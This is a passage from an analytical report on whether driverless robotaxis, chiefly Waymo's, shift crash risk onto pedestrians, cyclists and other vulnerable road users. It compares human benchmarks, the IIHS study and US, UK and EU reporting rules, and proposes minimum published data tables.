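The adjustment for location matters much more. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, calculated human injury-crash rates for four of the same cities without reweighting them towards the streets Waymo uses. The table applies the same 32% upward correction to these rates to make them comparable with Waymo's.

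| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS study, after correction | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two sources' benchmarks are nearly the same for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but for San Francisco, Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. The benchmarks also cover different years. A benchmark for the whole region is probably too low for a fleet that works mainly in the city, but it is unclear whether location explains the entire gap.

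San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. If the human injury-crash rate used for the city were 1.87 instead of 6.71, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 82%.

A harsher test is to assume that the benchmarks for people outside the car are 3.6 times too high in every city. Human drivers would then have had about 26 pedestrian crashes, 18 cyclist crashes and 12 motorcycle crashes, compared with Waymo's 7, 9 and 8. The difference for motorcyclists could then easily be due to chance, but the finding for pedestrians and cyclists would still hold.

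Time of day could matter too. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study, found that Waymo's cars drove more than human drivers do in dense areas and late at night, when crash rates are higher. Human drivers who drove in the same pattern would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers overall. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes (77% to 88%) than that benchmark.

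That adjustment may not suit every group. Late at night there are more drunk drivers but probably fewer cyclists and children on the street, so a fleet that works late may meet fewer cyclists and children per mile. Waymo's figures cannot show how much of the gain for cyclists comes from meeting fewer of them.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while the benchmark includes old cars without modern safety equipment. This is the risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen describe. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than ones from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference in claims. Those percentages combine all claimants, so the comparison could be different for pedestrians, who benefit from a car's automatic braking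 but not from its seat belts.

### Have the results changed over time?

The main pattern has not changed since early 2025. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, examined Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles and found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types, though for the rarer types a harmful effect could have been too small to detect at that mileage.

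By December 2025, Waymo was reporting a 92% reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians. In March 2026, it reported reductions of 93% for pedestrians and 84% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Three months later, the figures were 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Judging from the published numbers, Waymo recorded roughly two more motorcycle injury crashes in those months and hardly any more involving cyclists, so these changes are too small to be evidence of a trend.

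All these figures are cumulative, so a new problem would show up in them slowly. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles. Suppose a software update made the cars twice as dangerous to cyclists as human drivers are, and the fleet drove another 20 million miles before anyone noticed. The fleet would have about ten more cyclist injury crashes, bringing its total to 19, compared with 70 for human drivers over the same distance. The published reduction would still be 73%.

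Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of its total because the fleet has grown quickly, and that dividing the record into shorter periods would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. Both points are fair, but a city worried about a particular update would still need the recent figures separately, even if they are imprecise.

### The IIHS study

To make the two records comparable, Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the companies' reports instead of raising the human figures to allow for unreported crashes. They read the descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors and the company name on the car. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case.

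Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 159 were judged possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. Based on those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two reportable crashes there, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction to more than three times the human rate.

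The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that this may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Waymo (2025) says that California's police data systematically leave out crashes with only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. Los Angeles is in the same state but doesn't show a similarly small reduction, so a statewide problem can't be the full explanation. But the study's injury figures suggest that San Francisco's smaller reduction comes mainly from minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in San Francisco, close to the 81% in Phoenix and 77% in Los Angeles, although these figures are based on only 14 crashes in total.

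For people outside the car, the study had too few crashes to be informative.

| Crashes of any severity | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4.2 | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclist | 2.5 | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 2.5 | 1 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |

IIHS found 19% more cyclist crashes than expected for human drivers, but this was based on three crashes where 2.5 were expected. If the researchers had judged one of the three too minor to report, the rate would have been about 20% lower than for human drivers. Such judgements matter a lot for cyclists and pedestrians. Across all companies, and including cars with safety drivers, Teoh and colleagues rejected 15 of 20 crashes with cyclists and 33 of 39 with pedestrians as too minor.

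The cyclist result does not contradict Waymo's 86% reduction. It covers less than a fifth of the distance that Waymo's figure does and includes crashes without injury. Its benchmark also comes from whole urban areas, where drivers may meet fewer cyclists per mile than in central San Francisco. Waymo's larger record is much stronger evidence about injuries to cyclists, though it depends on a benchmark that Waymo designed. Waymo publishes the underlying crash lists and mileage so others can repeat the calculation.

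### Who runs into whom

Jang also found from the companies' crash reports that automated cars rear-ended another vehicle about 0.12 times for every time they were rear-ended (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), counting only crashes above a minimum severity. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because each rear-end crash has one driver who strikes and one who is struck. Without Waymo, the ratio was similar, at 0.14, but the interval was wider (0 to 0.45).

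Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern in rates. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of the other vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though the interval for that result just includes no change. This fits the small gain in front-to-rear crashes in Waymo's own record, since a car has less control over whether it is hit from behind than over whether it hits the vehicle ahead.

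Harder braking could also cause some of the remaining rear-end crashes, in which case the ratio of 0.12 understates how often automated cars strike others. But in the rear-end crashes Jang studied, automated cars were stopped at impact no more often than human-driven ones.

In other crashes, automated cars were stationary much more often than human-driven vehicles. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. As in the cyclist crashes that Amondi analysed, a stationary car may still have stopped in a bad place.

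Both studies depend partly on descriptions written by the companies. Jang used a language model to read them and instructed it to judge who hit whom only from which parts of the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes, the form's contact data indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Its answers tended to follow the company's account instead. Jang therefore based the rear-end ratio on the form's data.

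### The effect of empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, while a robotaxi often drives empty between passengers. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was on board in 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable driverless crashes (48%). In Jang's wider sample of driverless crashes, the share was 52%.

Empty cars lower the number of injury crashes without protecting anyone outside. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance. In 40, only people in the driver's own car are hurt. In 50, someone in another vehicle is hurt, and in 10, a pedestrian is. Robotaxis that crashed as often and in the same ways, but were empty half the time, would have only 20 injury crashes of the first kind. Total injury crashes would fall by 20%, but just as many pedestrians would be hurt, and the share of injury crashes that hurt a pedestrian would rise from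 10% to 12.5%.

Jang measured the size of this effect in crashes above the same minimum severity.

| | Crashes | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless, empty | 87 | 14% |
| Driverless, with passengers | 80 | 44% |
| All driverless | 167 | 28% |
| Human-driven | 103,096 | 66% |

The share of crashes that cause an injury differs by 37.5 percentage points between driverless and human-driven cars, but by only 21.8 points when the driverless car has passengers. By this calculation, empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The estimate is rough because trips with passengers may follow different routes, at different times and speeds, from trips without them. It also leaves out how often crashes happen, so it does not mean that 42% of Waymo's overall safety benefit comes from empty cars.

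Waymo replies that it counts an injury to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that even an empty car can injure other people. It adds that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. That is a good answer for collisions between vehicles, but it is weak evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, because hitting one of them seldom sets off an airbag. The injury record lists pedestrians and cyclists separately, and those figures are better evidence for them. The person hurt in a pedestrian crash is nearly always the pedestrian, so empty seats cannot explain a 93% reduction.

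But driving between passengers adds miles, and every mile carries some risk to people outside the car. Waymo argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised overall traffic by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. The 80% threshold does not follow from the 82% reduction. At 18% of the human rate, the fleet would cause more injury crashes than the driving it replaces if it drove more than about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it removed. For front-to-rear crashes, the limit is 1.9 miles. Where passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, the fleet replaces no driving, so all its miles add risk.

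### Crashes that Waymo does not count

Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo. If a cyclist swerves to avoid the car and falls, the company may have to report the crash to the federal government, but it leaves the crash out of its injury figures. Waymo says it does this because police data do not list vehicles that nothing touched, so including such crashes for Waymo alone would make its cars look worse than human drivers. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves injuries without contact unmeasured for both. If robotaxis cause more of these injuries than human drivers do, for example by stopping where cyclists do not expect it, the published reduction would not change.

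Waymo's figures include crashes in which somebody hits a car that has stopped unexpectedly in the road, but not those in which a cyclist steers around the car and collides with something else. The figures therefore cover only part of the danger from these stops, although Waymo says they cover it.

The rule also excludes cars in a valid parking space, including those within 18 inches of the kerb, because parked vehicles count as fixed objects in police data. A cyclist who hit a robotaxi's opening door at the kerb might therefore go uncounted. The same exclusion applies to human drivers, but taxis stop to let people out far more often per mile than private cars do.

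Counting by contact also includes crashes that a better driver might not have avoided. In one report to NHTSA, Waymo described a car that had begun a right turn on a green light and stopped in the crosswalk to yield to a cyclist. The cyclist left the pavement against a red pedestrian light, rode into the side of the stationary car, fell and went to hospital by ambulance. Waymo's count and the human benchmark both include such crashes, whoever was at fault. Removing them from only one would distort the comparison, and police files often don't contain enough information to sort both by fault.

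Teoh and colleagues assumed that a crash would probably not reach the police if someone complained of pain but left the scene. This is a reasonable way to match police records, which also miss similar injuries in crashes involving human drivers, but it leaves some injured people out of the count. Waymo counts any alleged injury, which is one reason its own injury rate of 0.67 per million miles is more than twice the 0.28 in the IIHS study.

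Waymo considers it highly unlikely that any injury crash is missing from its record, because its sensors detect contact and the law requires a report. The company may still never learn of some injuries, but it would have to miss a very large share of them to hide a risk shift. Waymo recorded nine cyclist injury crashes. If it had missed half, the true number would be 18, still 72% below the benchmark for human drivers. Cyclists' risk would reach that benchmark only if Waymo had missed 56 of 65.

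### Groups without a row of their own

Waymo classifies crashes separately for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not for children, wheelchair users, road workers or scooter riders. A child on foot or a person in a wheelchair presumably counts as a pedestrian. A Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, and the child had minor injuries, so that crash is probably one of the seven. There is no separate benchmark for crashes involving children.

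The total of seven still limits how much harm to any one group could be hidden in the record. If children made up a fifth of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected from human drivers, that would be about 19, so their number would have fallen even if all seven of Waymo's crashes had involved children. The same is true of any group that accounts for more than 7.5% of the expected crashes (seven divided by 93). Wheelchair users almost certainly account for less. If they made up 1%, human drivers would have had about one crash involving a wheelchair user, and Waymo could have had none, one or several without changing the pedestrian row much.

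Scooter riders are the hardest group to track in crash records. Teoh and colleagues could identify them in the companies' descriptions but not in police data, so they left scooter riders out of the comparison by crash type. Across all companies, they found ten crashes with scooters or similar devices and judged four to be possibly reportable, a higher proportion than for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. With only ten crashes, the difference could be chance, and nobody can say whether the rate is better or worse than for human drivers. The data used for *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* put collisions with scooters or bicycles under "Multiple Vehicle Collision", so an analyst who relied on that label would count an injured scooter rider as part of a crash between vehicles.

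The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo says it has driven too few miles on them. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied. Few people walk or cycle there, but motorcyclists, road workers and drivers standing beside broken-down cars are still exposed to traffic. Speeds are much higher on freeways, so the 82% reduction for motorcyclists on city streets is a poor guide to their risk from a driverless car on a freeway.

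### Companies that publish no mileage

Everything known about injury rates over many miles of driving concerns Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage.

Teoh and colleagues identified 50 possibly reportable crashes involving Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, and ten involving its competitor Zoox. In 41 of the Cruise crashes, the car had no human driver on board. Two of those 41 involved pedestrians, one a cyclist and one a motorcyclist. These four crashes were 10% of Cruise's driverless total, compared with 8% for Waymo, but the two companies could have similar shares and very different rates of such crashes.

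*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used some early mileage data from California's utilities regulator to compare crash rates in San Francisco, and found a higher rate for Cruise than for Waymo. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 miles without a driver. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would average 0.06 reportable pedestrian crashes over that distance, so even a tenfold increase in risk to pedestrians would probably have gone undetected.

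Regulators cannot rely entirely on what a company reports. In 2024, Cruise entered a consent order with NHTSA over its failure to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo points out that NHTSA can investigate reports that seem inconsistent, but when a report omits something, the agency first has to learn that it is missing.

A study meant to cover every company can end up describing just one, because companies fill in the federal form differently. For a car without a driver, Waymo enters "None" under the type of operator, while Cruise entered "Remote". Jang found 456 crashes for 2021 to 2024 when selecting only the reports marked "None", and 455 of them were Waymo's. Including remote operators raised the total to 576 and lowered Waymo's share to 79%. An analyst who selected only "None" could publish a result about driverless cars in general that left out nearly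 every pedestrian and cyclist hit by another company's car.

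## Which uneven safety results are acceptable, and what must be reported?

The hypothetical System A reduced total injuries by 58% but injured 50% more cyclists. Even with perfect injury data, a city would have to choose a standard before deciding whether to allow it. The city could require that total harm falls, that no group ends up worse off than with human drivers, or that the people most at risk get equal or greater protection.

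The table applies these standards to Systems A and B from the invented city and to a new System C. System C slows down and leaves more room near cyclists, but other drivers run into it more often, so it protects car occupants less well than System B. As before, cyclists account for 2% of the time people spend on the road.

| | Human drivers | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
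| Car occupants injured | 90 | 27 | 27 | 45 |
| Cyclists injured | 10 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Total injured | 100 | 42 | 34 | 49 |
| Cyclists' share of injuries divided by their share of road time | 5.0 | 17.9 | 10.3 | 4.1 |
| Does total harm fall? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is every group at least as safe as before? | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the gap between cyclists and others narrow? | – | No | No | Yes |

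A city that cared only about the total would choose System B, and would prefer A to C even though A injures almost four times as many cyclists. A city that wanted to narrow the gap would accept only C. But C would fail the much harder test of full equality, because fewer than one cyclist would be injured if cyclists faced the same hourly risk as car occupants do under C.

### Reducing total harm

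Utilitarians defend the first standard because it counts every injury equally, whoever suffers it. It also accounts for the harm caused by delay. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect automated cars would allow many deaths that cars merely safer than human drivers could prevent.

Suppose System A is ready now and engineers need more time to turn it into System B. While the city waits, human drivers injure 63 more car occupants and five fewer cyclists than System A would have. The delay causes about 13 more occupant injuries for each cyclist injury it prevents.

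But the five extra cyclists hurt by System A gain nothing when it spares 63 occupants, and they did not choose to ride in the car or agree to the risk. As the earlier arithmetic showed, judging systems by the total number of people hurt also gives small groups very little protection.

### Leaving no group worse off

Koopman and Widen argue that lower total harm should not excuse a transfer of risk onto a vulnerable group. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by the European Commission's expert group, makes a similar demand of each new model or software update, so a company could not offset a bad version with an earlier version's good record. The report also rules out treating cleaner air or less congestion as compensation for more injuries. The benchmark should be human-driven cars with the same modern safety features, which would remove any risk subsidy.

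The harm caused by delay is the most serious problem for this standard, but a city can often reduce that harm by restricting a system instead of banning it. For example, if System A's extra harm to cyclists happens after dark, the city could allow it to operate only in daylight.

| Injuries (occupants + cyclists) | By day | After dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 + 6 | 30 + 4 | 100 |
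| System A | 18 + 5 | 9 + 10 | 42 |
| System A by day, human drivers after dark | 18 + 5 | 30 + 4 | 57 |

Keeping System A off the road at night would leave both groups safer than before and still achieve about three-quarters of the reduction in injuries. If the extra harm were spread evenly over the day and the city, no such restriction would work, and the city would have to choose between the two groups.

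The standard also depends on how finely the city divides people into groups. Almost any system will raise the risk for somebody, such as cyclists in dark clothing at one junction, so a rule that protected every possible group would block almost every system. The city therefore has to name the protected groups in advance, and the rule won't protect any group it leaves out.

Proving compliance for each update is even harder. In the earlier example, an equally safe fleet needed about 170 million miles to have a good chance of passing the cyclist safety test. A company that updates its software every few months might never drive that far with one version. The expert group accepts that conclusive injury statistics could take decades, and recommends also tracking near-collisions, sudden braking and how well individual functions work, such as recognising traffic lights.

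### Protecting the people most at risk

The expert group's fifth recommendation goes further and would use automated cars to correct existing inequalities on the road. If cyclists' share of deaths is larger than their share of time on the road, regulators could require manufacturers to show how their cars will reduce the ratio between the two. A car might slow down when it detects a cyclist, or give the cyclist more space at the expense of less vulnerable road users. The group says this would correct a disadvantage that comes partly from how people drive now, so it would not mean valuing cyclists' safety more highly than other people's. It suggests that young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired vision might also need extra caution.

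The recommendation applies only if the car can reliably detect and respond to the group, the group's harm is high relative to its exposure, and no other group's total harm rises above its current level. The first condition could exclude the people detectors miss most often, although measures such as driving more slowly near schools could still protect some of them.

A ratio can also improve because more people in other groups are injured. Imagine a System D that injures seven cyclists, as System B does, but 70 car occupants instead of 27. Cyclists' share of injuries divided by their share of road time would be 4.5, better than the 5.0 under human drivers and B's 10.3. Yet System D injures 43 more car occupants than B and no fewer cyclists. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. The expert group's condition on other groups would not exclude System D, because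 its 70 occupant injuries are fewer than the 90 under human drivers.

A regulator could avoid this by looking at cyclists' absolute risk as well as the ratio. It would then have no reason to prefer D to B, but it would still have to choose between B and C. System C spares three more cyclists than B but injures 18 more occupants. Someone who prioritizes the people in most danger might accept that, particularly if the cyclists' injuries are more severe.

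### Small choices over many trips

Few real decisions look like a choice between two identifiable people. Azim Shariff, Iyad Rahwan and Jean-François Bonnefon, who chaired the expert group, argued that the ethical problem lies mostly in small adjustments that move risk from one group to another over millions of trips. They compared these adjustments to bull bars, rigid bars on the front of some cars that protect the vehicle but make a collision more dangerous for a pedestrian. It is usually impossible to tell which pedestrian would have lived without the bars, but the effect can appear in the statistics.

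Overtaking a cyclist gives a simple example, here with invented numbers. Leaving more room for the cyclist moves the car closer to oncoming traffic.

| Collisions in a billion overtakes | 1 metre from the cyclist | 1.5 metres from the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| With cyclists | 100 | 50 |
| With oncoming vehicles | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 90 |

When the car passes a cyclist at 1 metre, the risk to the cyclist is only one in 10 million, so no single overtake seems to pose a dilemma. Across the fleet, the extra half metre prevents 50 collisions with cyclists and causes 20 with oncoming vehicles, so the wider gap gives the lower total. But if human drivers would have had 30 collisions with oncoming vehicles, the wider gap would leave the people in those vehicles worse off. The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which would reduce both risks and delay its passenger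 by a few seconds.

The expert group applies this reasoning to emergencies in which a car cannot avoid hitting someone. It says regulators may accept whatever the car does then if that behaviour follows from fair rules for distributing risk in ordinary driving. It does not propose a list of whom to save. To check those rules, someone outside the company would need to know how the resulting injuries are distributed. The group's recommendations are advisory and do not oblige any company to publish that information.

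### What US companies have to report

The Standing General Order is the only national source of US data on crashes involving driverless cars. Its third amendment took effect in June 2025. According to NHTSA, a company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and any of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
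- a vehicle hit a vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a tow truck took a vehicle away.

The company must report less serious crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

A collision that injures a cyclist is therefore reportable even if the cyclist never goes to hospital. But the amendment removed many minor crashes between vehicles from the data, which makes comparisons over time misleading. For example, if a fleet has 100 crashes a year, five of them with vulnerable road users, and the new thresholds exclude 40 minor crashes between vehicles, the share with vulnerable road users rises from 5% to 8.3% without any change in how the cars drive.

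The order does not require companies to report mileage, though NHTSA can ask for it during an investigation. The agency considered adding a mileage requirement this year and decided against it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, describes the order as an early-warning system for defects that is not designed for comparing technologies. NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses or independent verification of what companies submit.

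That is a reasonable way to look for defects such as the school bus fault, but inadequate for finding a shift in risk. David Harkey, president of IIHS, says the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets expand on a large scale.

NHTSA's main objection is the burden on companies, but a basic mileage report would probably add little. The agency expects 67 companies to report crashes of automated driving systems each year, and allows two hours for each crash report. If a monthly mileage table also took two hours, it would add 1,608 hours a year (67 × 12 × 2). That is about 8% of the 19,208 hours the programme now requires, and much less than the 12,111 hours NHTSA has cut from its estimate of the burden.

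An outsider can calculate a cyclist injury rate for Waymo but not for its competitors, because only Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Outsiders can't calculate rates for children or wheelchair users for any company. Companies must report hitting someone in a wheelchair, but the public data have no separate field for a victim's age or wheelchair use, so an analyst would have to rely on the written description.

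Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of that description confidential, and the descriptions often omit important facts. Jang examined 512 crashes whose forms named a police agency and found that at least 237 of the descriptions did not mention the police. A researcher who searched the descriptions for "child" or "wheelchair" could miss many cases for the same reason.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give it another chance to require mileage reporting. The federal regulatory agenda lists a separate planned rulemaking that would seek comment on how to assess automated driving and identify measures for tracking safety outcomes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

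### Braking rules and the law outside the United States

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in 2024, sets a performance test but no reporting duty, so it produces no injury rates for any group. As issued, it gave manufacturers of most new cars and light trucks until September 2029 to install systems that brake for vehicles and pedestrians, including pedestrians in the dark. The tests use adult and child dummies but do not include cyclists or wheelchair users, so a car could pass without being able to brake for either.

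Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve overall road safety in Great Britain. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The second resembles the total-harm standard, and a system like A could satisfy it. Neither aim refers to particular groups, though ministers could add a test for group outcomes when they write the principles.

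The Act also requires the government to monitor how automated vehicles perform and to publish reports. Outsiders could calculate a cyclist injury rate only if those reports contain enough detail. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closer to addressing how risk is distributed. In an unavoidable crash, a car must not weigh people's lives by their personal characteristics or put its occupants' protection above that of people outside. Both rules govern the car's design, and a car could obey them and still injure more cyclists because it detects them badly. Manufacturers must report safety problems to the authorities once a vehicle is on the road, but the regulation does not give the public the injury counts and mileage needed to calculate each group's injury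 rate.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited. Cyclist injuries should therefore be very rare, but road workers and people beside broken-down cars remain exposed. The UN's broader rules for automated driving rely on a documented safety argument, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use. An approval authority could use this monitoring to compare groups, but outsiders could do so only if the authority or the manufacturer published the figures.

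### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations on the quality, transparency and interpretation of studies that compare automated cars with human drivers. The recommendations for RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) came from a working group that met in Washington in January 2024, with members from universities, insurers, IIHS and companies including Waymo and Cruise. Waymo says the checklist is being developed into an international standard.

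The checklist requires researchers to address differences in how crashes are reported, use matching units for crashes and exposure, and state where the cars drove and whether a human was supervising. When the best method is unclear, researchers should choose a method that is more likely to understate the automated system's safety than to exaggerate it. They should also avoid applying results for minor crashes to serious ones, which may have different causes.

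One of its recommendations is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. Comparing groups by miles per crash could hide a large difference between them in the same way.

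Scanlon and colleagues encourage researchers to break results down by crash type, severity, location and type of road. They caution that real differences are harder to detect in smaller subsets, and ask researchers to justify which subsets they report and which they leave out. But that justification is only "recommended", and nothing on the list requires separate results for pedestrians or cyclists, so a study could meet every requirement while publishing only a single total.

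The checklist also prioritizes crashes that injure or could injure vehicle occupants. One way it suggests to make the data comparable is to count only crashes that deployed an airbag or changed a vehicle's speed by more than a set amount. This works well for collisions between cars, but it would exclude most collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, because hitting a person barely slows a car. If the checklist becomes a standard, requiring a table of injuries by type of road user would correct this imbalance, even if some counts were too small for firm conclusions.

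### The smallest useful set of data

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that data collected for monitoring do not automatically support comparisons. Anyone comparing two systems should state which ability they are comparing, which outcome and exposure they measured, where the systems operated, how the data were produced and what the benchmark was. Three published tables would cover most of this for a claim that a fleet is safer for cyclists.

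| Table | Who publishes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries involving the fleet | Operator | Each injured person's way of travelling, age band, use of a mobility aid and severity of injury, and whether the car touched them |
| Miles without a human driver | Operator | All miles, including those driven empty |
| Human benchmark | Public authority | Injuries to the same groups, vehicle miles, and the estimated share of each group's injuries missing from police records |

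All three tables would need the same breakdown by city, road type, daylight or darkness, and period. Without that, an analyst could not tell a dangerous fleet from one that drives on dangerous streets, or separate a recent problem from years of good results. Every operator would also have to use the same definitions, so that the same person is not counted as a scooter rider by one company and a pedestrian by another.

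Much of this already exists. Waymo publishes its mileage by city and a list of its crashes, and police files usually include a victim's age. They are less likely to have a field for wheelchair use, so a city might have to add one. Estimating the share of injuries missing from police files requires linking them to hospital records, as San Francisco did.

A first check could do without near misses, video and encounter counts, though all would be useful. If the fleet and the human drivers in the benchmark use the same streets at the same times, they should pass roughly the same number of cyclists per mile. Encounter counts become necessary when the two groups drive in different places, or when an analyst wants to know why their rates differ.

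Even with complete tables from one company, it would take years to learn much about the risk to wheelchair users. Combining data from several companies would help. Ten fleets with 200 million miles each would together reach the 2 billion miles needed to detect a doubling of risk for the rare group in the earlier example. But the combined result could hide one dangerous fleet among nine safe ones, so each company's counts should still be reported separately.

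Very detailed tables could also identify people. In a small city, a row for children in wheelchairs injured after dark in a particular month might describe only one person. The authority could publish only yearly figures for the rarest groups and let approved researchers see the more detailed figures under confidentiality rules.

Someone also needs to check the operators' figures. Lin and colleagues note that the company with the best data often has an interest in the result, and recommend transparent methods and independent replication where possible. Checking the figures against hospital records each year would be easier if hospitals asked injured pedestrians and cyclists whether the vehicle that hit them or that they swerved to avoid had a driver.
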